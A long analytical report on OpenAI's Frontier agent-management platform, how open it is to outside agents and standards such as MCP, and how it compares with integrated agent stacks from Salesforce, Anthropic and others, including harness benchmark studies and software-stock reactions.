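# OpenAI Frontier: how open it is to outside agents and business systems

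## What OpenAI launched in February 2026

OpenAI Frontier is a software platform on which large companies build, run and manage AI agents. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to plan tasks and carry them out with tools and other software. OpenAI announced Frontier on 5 February 2026 and offered it first to a small group of corporate customers. The platform connects agents to customers' existing software, such as Salesforce for sales records and Workday for staff records, and OpenAI said it would also work with other vendors' agents. How fully the platform does this matters to buyers, because a firm reaches much of its data through whoever manages its agents.

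### An agent at work in an office

Suppose a firm has an agent check suppliers' invoices. An invoice arrives for 40 chairs. The agent looks up the purchase order in the accounting software, finds that the firm ordered 36, and writes to the supplier about the difference. When a corrected invoice arrives, the agent submits the payment for a human to approve. The accounting software is a *system of record*, meaning that it holds the firm's authoritative data on a subject, in this case what the firm ordered and owes. If the agent's notes differ from the accounting software, the firm goes by the software.

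The AI model inside the agent cannot open a file or send an email by itself. The *harness* is the code around the model that lets it do these things. It gives the model the invoice, lists the tools the model may call, passes each request to the accounting software, returns the answer and keeps track of the steps. The *runtime* is the computing environment where this work happens and where the unfinished case is kept for two days until the supplier replies. The harness and runtime can come from different companies. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) announced a developer service that September in which OpenAI hosts the harness, while the developer chooses whether to keep the agent's files and code on OpenAI's machines, a partner's or the developer's own.

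Nothing described so far would stop the agent from paying the invoice on its own, or warn the finance director that it misreads one invoice in thirty. For that a company needs a *management layer*, software that registers, authorises, monitors and evaluates its agents. Vendors often call this a control plane. TechInformed noted in its coverage of Frontier that Microsoft was promoting Agent 365 as "the control plane for AI agents". A firm can manage a single agent without this layer, but probably not four hundred agents from six vendors. OpenAI wants Frontier to be that layer. *The next phase of enterprise AI* (Dresser, 2026), a note by the company's chief revenue officer two months after the launch, described Frontier as the layer "governing all of a company's agents".

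### Frontier's layers

The launch post, *Introducing OpenAI Frontier* (OpenAI, 2026), shows the design in a diagram of stacked layers. People reach their agents through the top layer, which consists of ChatGPT Enterprise (the version of the chatbot for companies), Atlas (OpenAI's web browser) and the customer's existing business applications. A clerk in the invoice example might therefore never open Frontier, and could question the agent from ChatGPT or the accounting software.

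The next row down shows the agents, under the labels "Your Agents", "OpenAI Agents" and "Third-Party Agents". An *outside agent* is any agent that OpenAI did not build, whether the customer or another vendor made it; a *third-party agent* is one from another vendor. Some of the customer's own agents will be new ones that staff make in Frontier. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces Frontier agent management platform and new GPT-5.3-Codex model* (2026), a worker types a description of the job into a chat box, connects the applications the agent will need and, if the job has many steps, adds "skills", reusable extensions for such work. Others will be agents that the firm built earlier with different tools. OpenAI promised to accommodate those too, with "no abandoning agents or applications you've already deployed".

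The first of the three working layers under the agents is evaluation and optimisation. Administrators get a dashboard with figures such as the number of support tickets an agent has handled and its success rate. Frontier also keeps an audit log of every task, which SiliconANGLE reported might include scores for an agent's accuracy or even its politeness. On optimisation, OpenAI wrote that feedback would make good behaviour improve over time, but it did not explain whether this would change the agent's instructions, its stored memories or the model underneath.

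Agent execution is the runtime in which agents work with files, run code, use tools and build up "memories" of past jobs to draw on later. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents*, which summarised OpenAI's briefing to reporters, it can run locally, in the customer's own cloud or on OpenAI's machines. OpenAI also promised fast access to its own models for urgent work, but made no such promise about other companies' models.

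OpenAI's business context layer gives agents shared access to company data and to knowledge of how work is done. It links data warehouses (central stores of data copied from many systems), customer-relationship software, ticketing tools and internal applications. OpenAI calls the result "a semantic layer for the enterprise", which roughly means that every agent interprets the data in the same way, so a "client" in the sales system and an "account" in the billing system are recognized as the same firm. VentureBeat added that the layer standardizes permissions and data-retrieval rules for agents built on the platform. In the invoice example, business context would supply the purchase order. It might also supply knowledge not recorded in any database field, such as that the purchasing manager always accepts a shortfall of one or two chairs.

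Each agent in Frontier has its own identity and explicit permissions, so a firm can let an invoice agent read purchase orders but bar it from releasing payments. On its product page in November 2026, OpenAI described a single identity and access management system for employees and agents, with logs of what agents do. The page also listed standards the platform is aligned with, including SOC 2 Type II and ISO/IEC 27001. These standards cover how a vendor protects data in general and don't test how an agent behaves.

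*Management for Agents*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, said that OpenAI had revealed little about the system, but reported that administrators could "build or import agents", connect data sources and manage billing from a single interface.

### Customers, price and availability

On 5 February 2026, Frontier was available to "a limited set of customers", with wider access to follow "over the next few months". Frontier had no public price, according to Lin's Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Unveils Frontier, a Product for Building 'AI Co-Workers'*. Companies that wanted it had to ask their OpenAI sales team.

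In an interview on launch day for TechTarget's *OpenAI Frontier AI agent platform targets enterprises*, an OpenAI spokesperson was franker than the launch post, confirming that Frontier was a combination of software and services and not yet a generally available packaged product. OpenAI's "forward-deployed engineers", who work inside the customer's organisation, would help connect OpenAI's existing tools to the customer's systems of record. The spokesperson expected that these engineers would "probably have to work on a more bespoke level". The first customers were therefore buying integration work at least as much as software. Engineers were still part of the offer in November 2026, when OpenAI's product page described an Enterprise Frontier Program staffed from a separate business, The OpenAI Deployment Company.

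OpenAI named HP, Intuit, Oracle, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber among the first adopters. It also wrote that dozens of existing customers, including the bank BBVA, Cisco and T-Mobile, had "already piloted Frontier's approach". Lin reported that dozens of clients were testing the product, while Axios reported that dozens of companies had already adopted it. Both accounts were more definite than OpenAI's wording, which leaves unclear how closely what these customers piloted resembled the finished platform. By April, Dresser was naming Oracle, State Farm and Uber as customers that used Frontier to build and manage agents across the company.

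The launch post described two results from OpenAI's work with businesses over the previous few years. OpenAI said a manufacturer had cut its production-planning work from six weeks to one day, and an energy producer had raised output by up to 5%, worth more than a billion dollars in revenue. It named neither company. TechTarget reported that OpenAI aimed to match outcomes like these with Frontier's six initial customers. The results are therefore examples of what OpenAI hoped Frontier would achieve, not measurements of Frontier's own performance.

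Much of Frontier's software already existed. The spokesperson told TechTarget that Frontier would bundle ChatGPT Enterprise, the Agents SDK (a code library for programmers who write agents) and AgentKit (a set of tools for assembling agents). Goldman (2026) recalled in *OpenAI announces Frontier, an AI agent platform for enterprises* that OpenAI sold ChatGPT Enterprise in 2023 as a help to human employees. OpenAI pitched Frontier around agents that log into applications and complete work without much human involvement. OpenAI told VentureBeat that Frontier would not replace the Agents SDK, AgentKit or its programming interfaces, which developers could still use separately. The new parts were mostly the shared context, the agent identities, and one place to monitor and evaluate everything.

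### The Model Context Protocol

The launch post refers to "open standards" without naming one. The only standard TechTarget could get details about was the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that AI applications use to reach outside tools and data. Two Anthropic engineers, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, created MCP, and Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, released it as open source in November 2024. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), MCP was meant to solve the problem that every new data source needed its own custom link to every AI application. Connecting six agent platforms to fifty business systems that way would mean writing and maintaining 300 links. Under MCP, each system's owner writes one "server" and each platform's maker writes one "client", for a total of 56 pieces of software. A *connector*, a ready-made link between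 an agent platform and one outside application, can then work on any platform that supports the protocol. By December 2025 there were more than 10,000 MCP servers, and ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all supported the standard.

On 9 December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to a new body under the Linux Foundation, the nonprofit that looks after the Linux operating system and many other shared software projects. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the new body, and Agentic AI Foundation (2025) lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among its top-tier members. The new body's board decides on budgets, members and new projects. MCP's maintainers still make the technical decisions, according to the project's blog post, Model Context Protocol (2025).

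Under the governance rules on the Model Context Protocol project's site in early December 2026, maintainer seats belong to individuals, and no company has a reserved one. Two lead maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers below them. The lead maintainers are Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky; the announcement of Delimarsky's promotion identifies him as an Anthropic employee (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The six core maintainers include Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services and Nick Cooper, who was on OpenAI's technical staff when the foundation began. OpenAI can therefore influence the standard but cannot change it alone, and people with Anthropic ties have the final say. The specification's Apache 2.0 licence limits the maintainers' power, because it lets anyone use, alter and redistribute the specification.

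### Three meanings of "open"

At the launch, OpenAI said Frontier had an "open agent execution environment" and was built on open standards, and it headed one part of its post "Opening the AI ecosystem". These uses of "open" refer to at least three different properties, and a product can have any one of them without the others.

OpenAI said outright that Frontier was open to other vendors' agents, though its executives' claims varied in strength. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of applications, told reporters that companies could use Frontier's agents alongside those of competitors such as Anthropic and Microsoft. That is a modest claim, because two agents can work alongside each other in one company without a common manager. Simo went further in the same call, saying that OpenAI had built the platform so that "all these software companies can deploy their agents on top of us", as quoted by Lin.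 Reuters reported a claim between the two, that Frontier "is meant to work with" agents from third parties (Seetharaman, 2026, *OpenAI unveils AI agent service as part of push to attract businesses*).

Accounts differ on whether a customer could use another company's model to build a new agent in Frontier. The Batch's *Management for Agents* described an interface for managing agents regardless of which models they use. VentureBeat wrote that OpenAI had not made clear whether it would open Frontier to other vendors' models and tools. Both could be right, since Frontier could manage a finished agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude without offering Claude for building new ones.

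OpenAI also claimed that Frontier was built on "open standards." MCP supports that claim for connections to data and tools, since it specifies how an AI application reaches them. But MCP does not give one vendor's management layer a way to register another vendor's agent, set its permissions or grade its work, which is what Frontier is for. OpenAI did not say at the launch which standard, if any, would cover those functions.

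The remaining sense of "open" is open source, meaning that the code is public and anyone may run and change it. OpenAI did not claim this for Frontier. It has released some of the parts developers use to build agents, including the Agents SDK and the command-line version of its coding agent Codex. Agentic AI Foundation lists both among OpenAI's contributions. The harness behind Codex is also public, so programmers can read how it handles model calls, tools and context, although OpenAI operates and maintains the copy that runs in the Agents API.

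## The case for one open platform run by OpenAI

OpenAI argues that agents stall in large companies because of how those companies build and run them. "What's slowing them down isn't model intelligence," it wrote in Frontier's launch post. Its solution is a single layer, run by OpenAI, that all of a company's agents share, no matter who made them.

### Why agents might need a shared layer

Large companies get agents from many places, partly because their existing software suppliers now sell them. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches OpenAI Frontier, aims to be AI agent orchestrator* observed that nearly all business-software vendors have a tool for building agents. These agents work with the data in the software they come with, such as sales records in sales software or complaints in help-desk software. For each new agent, staff also have to connect it to data, decide what it may access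 and teach it how the firm works. OpenAI wrote that many agent applications fail because they lack this context, and that adding agents can leave a company with more complexity. If the firm did this work once, in a layer open to every agent, the next agent would be easier to install and would start with more context.

The case for a shared layer rests more on permissions, records of what agents did, and agreement about what the data means than on connectors, because MCP already saves companies much of the work of connecting agents to data. Suppose a firm has ten agents and its sales department decides that "active customer" will no longer include anyone who hasn't bought in a year. With a shared layer, someone can change the definition in one entry instead of finding out which of the ten agents use the old one and correcting each of them.

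OpenAI compares this to hiring, arguing that agents need the same induction, access to the right systems, limits and feedback that companies give new staff. The comparison works well for access and induction, because a new accountant gets a login and a handbook wherever she trained. It works less well for feedback. A manager can correct any employee, but a third-party agent's instructions and model usually belong to its vendor, who may have to make the correction.

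The most detailed evidence in the launch post comes from a company whose engineers spent nearly half their time finding out why hardware tests had failed. Agents that could use simulation logs, internal documents and code together cut the search from about four hours per failure to a few minutes. OpenAI also wrote that salespeople at an investment company gained over 90% more time with customers, and Axios reported that, according to OpenAI, a technology company saved 1,500 hours a month in product development. The hardware case supports the claim that agents work better when they can see across several systems. But OpenAI named none of these customers and didn't compare the results with similar agents working without a shared layer. It also didn't describe agents from different makers sharing anything, which is the part of the argument most important to openness.

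In June 2026, HP was extending Frontier to customer service, software development, employee workflows and internal operations, according to *HP Deploys OpenAI Frontier Enterprise AI Platform Across Global Operations* (Abdullahi, 2026). This fits OpenAI's prediction that a shared layer becomes more useful as more of the business joins it, although the list of departments doesn't show how many of the agents came from outside.

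### What Simo and Dresser told reporters

At the launch briefing, Simo, the head of applications, made the case from her experience running Instacart, a grocery-delivery company. Giving her teams there the best AI tools meant assessing hundreds of software vendors. "We spent months integrating each of the ones that we selected," she said, as Goldman reported. Even then, each tool did one job and had no link to the others, so the company was "just reinforcing silos upon silos". Frontier is meant to solve this second problem, the lack of links between tools, which better connectors would not have fixed even if they had shortened the integration.

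Simo conceded that OpenAI could not supply everything a company needs, though a buyer with the problem she described might reasonably want a single vendor. She called Frontier "a recognition that we're not going to build everything ourselves" and said that companies would need many partners. Fanatical Futurist (2026), a technology blog, carries a blunter version: "We're not going to build every single AI agent that companies need." The case for openness depends heavily on this admission, because if OpenAI won't build the agent that a hospital or a law firm needs, a platform limited to OpenAI's agents would leave that customer with a second system to manage.

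Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, said on the call that most companies still lacked "a simple way to unleash the power of agents as teammates", one that would let agents work inside the business "without the need to rework everything". By April 2026 she was contrasting Frontier more sharply with its competitors, writing that other products keep agents inside one application or environment, while Frontier lets them move across a company's systems and data.

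Dresser argued that OpenAI should run the shared layer because it is one of the few companies building everything "from infrastructure and models to the interfaces employees use every day". She added that employees already know how to use ChatGPT, which makes a rollout easier. These are good reasons to expect OpenAI's own agents to work well on Frontier, but weaker reasons to trust OpenAI with a competitor's agent, since owning all the parts mainly benefits agents made from those parts.

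### Whose agents OpenAI said it would accept

The analyst firm Futurum Group wrote that Frontier supports third-party agents, "including those built on models from Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft". The mention of Anthropic and Microsoft traces back to Simo's remark at the briefing about working alongside competitors' agents. Fanatical Futurist attributes a stronger statement to OpenAI, that agents from Microsoft, Oracle and SAP can be adopted through Frontier. The mention of Google is harder to trace, and neither the launch post nor Seetharaman's Reuters report names a rival whose agents Frontier would accept.

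Futurum's wording also covers two different situations. If a customer's own programmers built an agent on a Google model, they could change its code so that it reports to Frontier. The customer can't rewrite an agent that Google sells and hosts, and would need Google's cooperation. OpenAI's statements amount to an invitation to these vendors, and don't show that Google, Microsoft or Anthropic had agreed to anything.

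### The Frontier Partners

Six smaller companies did accept an invitation. OpenAI announced them at the launch as Frontier Partners and called them "AI-native builders", meaning that their businesses grew up around AI:

- Abridge and Ambience sell software that turns conversations between doctors and patients into draft medical notes.
- Clay's agents research potential customers for sales teams.
- Decagon and Sierra make customer-service agents, which answer questions and handle requests such as refunds.
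- Harvey's agents help lawyers with research, document review and drafting.

The list fits Simo's admission, since most of this work requires knowledge of a particular field. It also includes two pairs of direct competitors, one in healthcare and one in customer service, so OpenAI evidently did not promise any partner exclusivity in either field.

The partners committed "to go deep with Frontier". OpenAI wrote that they would work with it to learn what customers need, design solutions and support deployment. VentureBeat described the work as designing solutions "within Frontier". The launch post includes no deadlines, revenue split or exclusivity terms, so the depth of the commitment is hard to judge.

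The benefit to partners is clearer. A young company selling to a bank normally has to connect its product to the bank's data and win approval for each permission before the product is useful. If the bank already runs Frontier, much of that work is done. Simo described Frontier as a distribution channel that could get software companies "inside large companies" without further fragmenting those companies' systems.

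Later in February, OpenAI recruited four consultancies: McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group, Accenture and Capgemini. Their consultants were to redesign clients' workflows, connect agents to existing software and supply industry expertise that OpenAI lacked, according to Fortune (2026). A partner whose agent already works on Frontier would be an easy choice for them to recommend. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) said in September that the company was opening ChatGPT to outside developers as a place where people and agents work together, and put ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week. The announcement did not cover Frontier's management functions, but ChatGPT is one of the ways employees reach agents on Frontier.

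The partners take a risk in return. In November 2026, OpenAI's product page listed customer support and revenue operations among the processes that Frontier's agents can automate. Customer support is Decagon's and Sierra's whole business, and revenue operations overlaps with Clay's. A partner that relies on Frontier to reach customers would depend on a company that can offer those customers a competing agent.

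The programme is also a limited test of openness. OpenAI's *Frontier Builders*, a separate set of company profiles, features Clay's founder among people whose companies are "built natively on OpenAI models". Managing an agent whose developer already pays for OpenAI's models requires less openness from OpenAI than managing one that runs on Claude or Gemini.

Little has been published since about what the six companies built. In the April note, Dresser credits the consultancies and three data and cloud companies (Amazon Web Services, Databricks and Snowflake) with helping customers integrate OpenAI's technology, but does not mention the Frontier Partners. The diagram on the November product page still shows third-party agents, but the page names none of the six companies and describes no integration with them.

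### One disputed bill, three agents

An invented example shows how the parts are supposed to work together. A firm supplies internet lines to businesses. One customer pays $400 a month for the line to each of her three offices. She closes an office in May and cancels its line, but the June bill is still $1,200, and she complains through the chat window on the firm's website.

A support agent from Decagon takes the complaint. The help-desk software lists the customer under her company's trading name, and the billing system uses the legal name. Frontier's business context layer matches the two names, so the agent can open the right bill and find the cancellation in the sales records. The agent's Frontier identity lets it read bills but not change them, so it passes the dispute and the cancellation notice to the finance agent.

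The firm's own programmers built the finance agent a year before it bought Frontier. The contract requires 30 days' notice, which would make the June charge correct. But the firm always waives the notice period for customers who keep other lines. No field in the billing system records this custom, but the finance agent finds it in the business context layer and calculates a $400 credit. Its permissions let it issue credits of up to $250 by itself, so it sends this one to a manager, who approves it. The support agent then tells the customer.

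Meanwhile, an OpenAI agent looks for the cause of the error. It uses the execution layer most, running code there to compare several thousand cancellations with the bills that followed. It finds that cancellations entered in the last two days of a month reach the billing system a month late, and lists 60 other customers the firm has overcharged.

The evaluation layer keeps a record of all three agents' work. If the customer writes back to say the credit is wrong, a supervisor can check whether the support agent opened the wrong bill or the finance agent miscalculated. With three separate products, she would have to work out what happened from three logs.

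Most of the benefit comes from the matched names, the unwritten waiver and the joint record. Without them, the support agent could still reach the billing system through MCP, but it would search for the trading name and find no match. The example also assumes that Decagon's agent obeys permissions set in Frontier and sends its records there, and that someone has written down the waiver. It further assumes that the finance agent can join the platform without a rewrite, through the import function that *Management for Agents* mentioned.

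### Why OpenAI would manage competitors' agents

OpenAI sells its own models, but it also helps customers run agents that use other companies' models. Simo gave reporters one reason, that working with customers' existing systems and third-party agents might lead companies to adopt OpenAI's tools faster. A bank with forty agents from other suppliers won't discard them to try Frontier. If it can keep them, OpenAI gains a customer and can compete to supply the bank's next agent.

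OpenAI's position in February 2026 made an open platform more attractive. Axios reported that observers saw Anthropic and Google as stronger with business customers, Anthropic because of its agents Claude Code and Cowork, and Google because of its existing relationships. Greg Osuri, who runs the computing company Overclock Labs, told Axios that OpenAI's broad focus had brought early success but was "coming back to bite them". In that position, OpenAI will find other companies' agents at nearly every large customer it approaches, so a platform that excluded them would be hard to sell. The incentive to stay open could therefore weaken if OpenAI's own agents came to dominate.

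Managing agents might also bring steadier revenue than selling access to a model. Developers can often switch models quickly when a better or cheaper one appears, but replacing the layer that holds a firm's permissions, definitions and agent memories would probably take longer. OpenAI advertises that layer as "building durable institutional memory over time", which benefits the customer and gives it a reason to keep paying OpenAI. The company also learns from each installation, because its engineers tell its researchers what they see at customers' sites, and the researchers use this to decide how the models need to improve.

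Constellation Research called OpenAI's plan "co-opetition", a mix of cooperation and competition. Salesforce and ServiceNow both partner with OpenAI and compete with it in the market for managing agents. Simo told software companies that Frontier was "excellent news" for them. Goldman reported that investors in these companies were less sure, fearing that OpenAI and Anthropic would come between the companies and their customers.

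Business customers have brought in a growing share of OpenAI's revenue since the launch. In April 2026 Dresser put that share at more than 40% and expected it to equal the consumer share by the end of the year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at a conference on 4 November that business customers already brought in most of the revenue (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026) reports that he also said annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) had risen 70% in the third quarter, while the business side had doubled. If both figures measure revenue in the same way, and business sales were at least half of the total by the end of the quarter, then they were at least 42.5% at its start, and all other revenue grew by less than half. OpenAI has not published Frontier's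 share of business sales, and other products, such as Codex, may account for more of the growth.

By December the pressure to sell had increased. Brockman told staff in a memo that "time-discounted revenue" was now the company's "north star", according to *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026), which also mentions reports that sales growth had stalled. Discounting normally means that money counts for less the later it arrives. By that measure, openness helps OpenAI if it wins large contracts quickly. It helps less when a customer uses Frontier to run agents on Claude, because Anthropic then collects the model fees and OpenAI collects only a management fee. Frontier launched without a public price, so outsiders can't tell how large that fee would be.

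## The case for agents built into a single vendor's stack

Most of OpenAI's competitors sell agents as part of a larger set of products. Salesforce's agents come with its sales software, Microsoft's with its office software, and Anthropic's with its Claude models. Dresser wrote that other products keep agents inside one application or environment, in effect calling them *closed stacks*, in which the model, harness, management layer and applications work only, or best, with one vendor's parts. Few products are completely closed or completely open, and the vendors have good arguments for making many of the parts themselves.

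### Agents where the data already is

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building and running agents. Goldman described Salesforce's plan as fleets of agents that work inside its customer-relationship software, and Microsoft's Copilot agents as the same idea for Microsoft 365, its suite of office software. Both companies are betting that customers will prefer such agents to a general-purpose OpenAI agent that works across every system. Lin noted that SAP and Oracle also sell agents that automate business processes. The same reasoning would apply to Workday, which holds staff records.

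Suppose a firm has a rule in Salesforce that a director must approve any discount above 20%, and a salesperson wants to offer a customer 25% off. An agent inside Salesforce is bound by the rule just as the salesperson is, because the software won't release the quote until a director approves it. An outside agent that works from a copy of the data in a warehouse gets the price but not the rule. Someone has to write the rule again on the outside agent's platform and update it there whenever the limit changes. OpenAI's shared layer may spare a firm from correcting each of ten agents separately, but it also adds another place where a rule can go out of date.

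Madhav Thattai, who runs Salesforce's agent-building platform, Agentforce, calls this part of the work the "last mile". When Frontier launched, he told VentureBeat that the value for a business lies in "the software layer that translates raw technology into trusted, autonomous execution", not in the AI model alone, and that agents in that layer need trusted business data. TechInformed lists "deterministic controls" among the Agentforce features he emphasises. These are fixed rules that give the same result every time, whatever the model suggests. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, made the same point in August 2026 when he said that "probabilistic intelligence alone doesn't run a company."

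*AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI aren't killing SaaS* (Kahn, 2026) describes two other reasons the software companies give. They have handled security and access controls for years, and they expect most work to involve both people and agents, which is easier if both use the same software. Kahn thought the companies might be right, but that they would have to prove it before OpenAI or Anthropic did the job as well or better.

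The evidence so far is mostly sales figures. The AI Economy's *Salesforce Spots Parallels with OpenClaw in Enterprise AI* reports that Salesforce had closed more than 18,500 Agentforce deals and that over 70% of customers had moved agents from pilot to full production. By November 2026 Salesforce also counted 185,000 users of Agentforce Coworker, an assistant for individual employees. *Salesforce Expands Agentforce Coworker* (2026), from Frontier Research, an analysis site for technology executives, notes that Salesforce didn't say how many of them paid the listed price. Salesforce's own figures show that customers want agents inside their sales software, but not that such agents make fewer mistakes than an outside agent given the same access.

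The argument is weaker for work that spans several systems. A disputed bill can involve help-desk software, a billing system and sales records, perhaps from three different vendors. Salesforce's discount rule doesn't help an agent post a refund in SAP, and a firm that buys each vendor's embedded agents has several sets of agents and no common record. Thattai's description of Agentforce as an "operating system for humans and agents" suggests that Salesforce wants to coordinate this wider work too. But outside its own software, Salesforce has to connect to other companies' data and rules much as OpenAI does.

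### Models and harnesses designed together

Anthropic owns no sales or accounting software, so its case for integration depends on building both the model and the harness, as it does for its coding agent, Claude Code. In January 2026 it launched Claude Cowork, a desktop agent that works in a folder the user selects, and described it as "Claude Code for the rest of your work". In February Cowork was still a research preview for Team and Enterprise customers. Runtime's *Here come the coworking agents* quoted a software founder, Claire Vo, who called Cowork a "thin wrapper on Claude Code" and found it poorly suited to non-technical users and too limited for technical ones.

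The technical argument starts with how agents are trained. After a model has learned from text, its developer trains it further by rewarding it for completing tasks, usually inside a harness, and the model adapts to that harness's tools and messages. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) measured this on MiniWoB++, a set of small tasks on web pages. Training made the model's preferences among actions specific to its training harness. Changing only how the harness presented the task, while keeping the correct action the same, could make the trained model fail most tasks.

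Training can also achieve more in one harness than in another. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers trained a small model on easy tasks separately in three harnesses, then tested each version in its own training harness. The versions completed 23%, 34% and 63% of a wider set of tasks. A company that owns both the model and the harness can design a good harness, train the model in it and ship the two together. OpenAI can also do this with Codex, so the argument supports OpenAI's own agents on Frontier as much as it supports Anthropic's.

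Experiments that hold the model fixed show that the harness matters, sometimes a great deal. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two versions of one harness on a model given very little room for context. The improved version, which shortened old tool results as space ran out and stepped in when the model repeated itself, raised the number of coding tasks solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. Trivedy (2026), in *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering*, reports that LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, moved its coding agent from the top 30 to the top five on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard by changing only the harness.

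Neither result requires one company to make both the model and the harness. Lewis's improved harness also helped three other models of different designs without retuning, and LangChain improved a harness around a fixed model. Osmani even reports in *Agent Harness Engineering* that Claude Opus 4.6 scored far lower on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in Claude Code than in a custom harness.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the claim more directly in *Finding the Right Fit*. They ran five models in four harnesses that accept any vendor's model. They also ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, their vendors' own harnesses. The tasks covered general computer use through a command line (TUA-Bench), professional work (ALE-CLI) and hard technical problems (Terminal-Bench 4). Scores are out of 100.

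| Benchmark | Claude in Claude Code | Claude in best other harness | GPT in Codex | GPT in best other harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUA-Bench | 68.9 | 65.4 | 63.7 | 66.4 |
| ALE-CLI | 54.3 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 58.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 49.2 | 57.1 | 55.6 | 60.3 |

Claude Code was Claude's best harness on two of the three benchmarks, and Codex was not GPT's best on any of them. This comparison is a little unfair to the vendors, because only one of the four alternatives has to beat their harness. Against the average of the four, the vendor's own harness scores higher in five of the six cases and trails by less than a point in the sixth. So it's a sensible default for a firm that won't test several. The choice can matter, since Claude scored only 30.2 on Terminal-Bench 4 in one of the alternatives.

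Li and colleagues traced much of the variation to how a harness reports failures. One harness set no time limit on commands, so when a command hung, the model received no response and waited. GPT usually set its own limits and did well with that harness. Another harness stopped a run after the model repeated the same faulty request several times, which mostly hurt Kimi K3, a Chinese model prone to that mistake. An independent harness maker can fix these details without owning the model.

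Small differences may also be noise. Claude Code's deficit of about eight points on Terminal-Bench 4 is five tasks out of 63. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) reran the same model in the same harness on 45 hard software-repair tasks, and the outcome changed on a median of 13% of tasks. Switching harnesses also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 tasks in three runs with Claude Code, and 37 and 38 in two harnesses from other makers. On a larger set of mostly easier tasks, Claude Code led by about two points, with a statistical range of zero to four.

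The harness did affect cost in some pairings. With GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Zhipu, a solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in the cheapest harness. With Claude Opus 5.5, the cost per attempt differed by under 10%.

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reached a similar result on 36 long AI-research tasks. Three models ranked in the same order whichever harness they used. For GPT-5.5 and Kimi, the vendors' own harnesses gave the highest average scores, but they beat an open-source harness by less than 0.01 on the study's scale.

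These studies suggest that designing a model and harness together brings a modest benefit on average, and that a good outside harness often matches or beats the one designed with the model. Most of the tasks involved code or a command line. A fair test of Thattai's argument would give Agentforce and an outside agent the same model, customer records and discount rules, and none of these experiments does that.

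### Per-seat licences and the fall in software shares

Software companies also have a financial reason to want customers to buy agents from them. Many charge per *seat*, a monthly fee for each employee who uses the software. Suppose a firm pays $100 a month for each of its 200 salespeople, or $20,000 in total, and agents then take over enough routine work that it needs only 140. If the firm buys those agents from OpenAI or Anthropic, the software company's monthly revenue from it falls to $14,000. If the software company can instead sell the firm an agent for each remaining salesperson at $50 a month, Salesforce's listed price for Coworker in November 2026, that revenue rises to $21,000.

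Kahn describes fewer seats and lost agent sales as separate threats. Software companies have responded by changing how they charge. Salesforce offers unlimited use of Agentforce for a fixed price, and ServiceNow was moving some of its agents to pricing based on use or results. Kahn compares the old per-seat pricing to a gym, whose best customers pay for memberships they don't use. Pricing by use would cost vendors some of the revenue from unused seats, even if they kept every customer.

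Investors had begun to worry about this before Frontier existed. On 29 January 2026, a large fund of software shares fell 5.4%, its biggest one-day drop since April 2025, and ServiceNow lost 10% despite solid results, according to CNBC's *Software Stocks Enter Bear Market On AI Disruption Fear*. The next day, Anthropic released 11 open-source plugins that adapt Cowork to fields such as law and marketing. When the selling deepened on 3 February, some investors told Reuters that the plugins were the main cause. The legal publisher Thomson Reuters fell nearly 18% and LegalZoom fell 19.7%, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026).

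*$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 software and services index had lost about $830 billion in value since 28 January by the close on Wednesday. OpenAI announced Frontier on Thursday morning, and the index fell another 4.6% that day, with Salesforce down 4.7% and ServiceNow down 7.6%. The article puts the total loss at about $1 trillion, so Frontier could have caused at most roughly $170 billion, about a sixth of it.

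OpenAI probably caused only part of Thursday's fall in share prices, because there was other news that day. Anthropic released a new Claude model, and Semafor's *Software stock rout deepens as new Claude tool targets financial work* (2026) attributed falls in financial-services shares to it. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had said it might double its capital spending, and CBA Newsroom's *Wall Street ends sharply down as AI worries weigh* (2026) attributed the wider market's decline to that. A week later, a Fortune (2026) newsletter called the cause a "one-two punch" of Anthropic and then OpenAI. The newsletter has the order right but gives OpenAI too large a share of the losses up to 5 February.

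Some analysts doubted the threat. Dan Ives of the investment firm Wedbush told ABC News that he did not see large companies leaving their traditional vendors, because AI tools are hard to roll out to thousands of employees whose work is built around other products (Zahn, 2026, *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week*). Months later, investors were still treating OpenAI as a danger to these vendors. On 26 June, ServiceNow and Workday shares rose more than 9% after a newspaper reported that OpenAI might delay its stock-market listing, according to Dow Jones' *ServiceNow, Salesforce and Other Software Stocks Surge as the OpenAI Threat Weakens*.

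### What the "closed" products accept from outside

By late 2026, Agentforce was open to a good deal of other companies' technology. Customers could run its agents on models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, according to IT-Online. Channel Post MEA's *Salesforce Launches Agentforce 3* reported that Agentforce 3, an earlier release, added MCP servers from more than 30 partners through a gateway. Companies could also install agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Cloud and others in Slack, Salesforce's workplace messaging service, but installing a partner's agent there does not bring it under a common management layer. Salesforce says Coworker can call on customers' own agents and outside systems.

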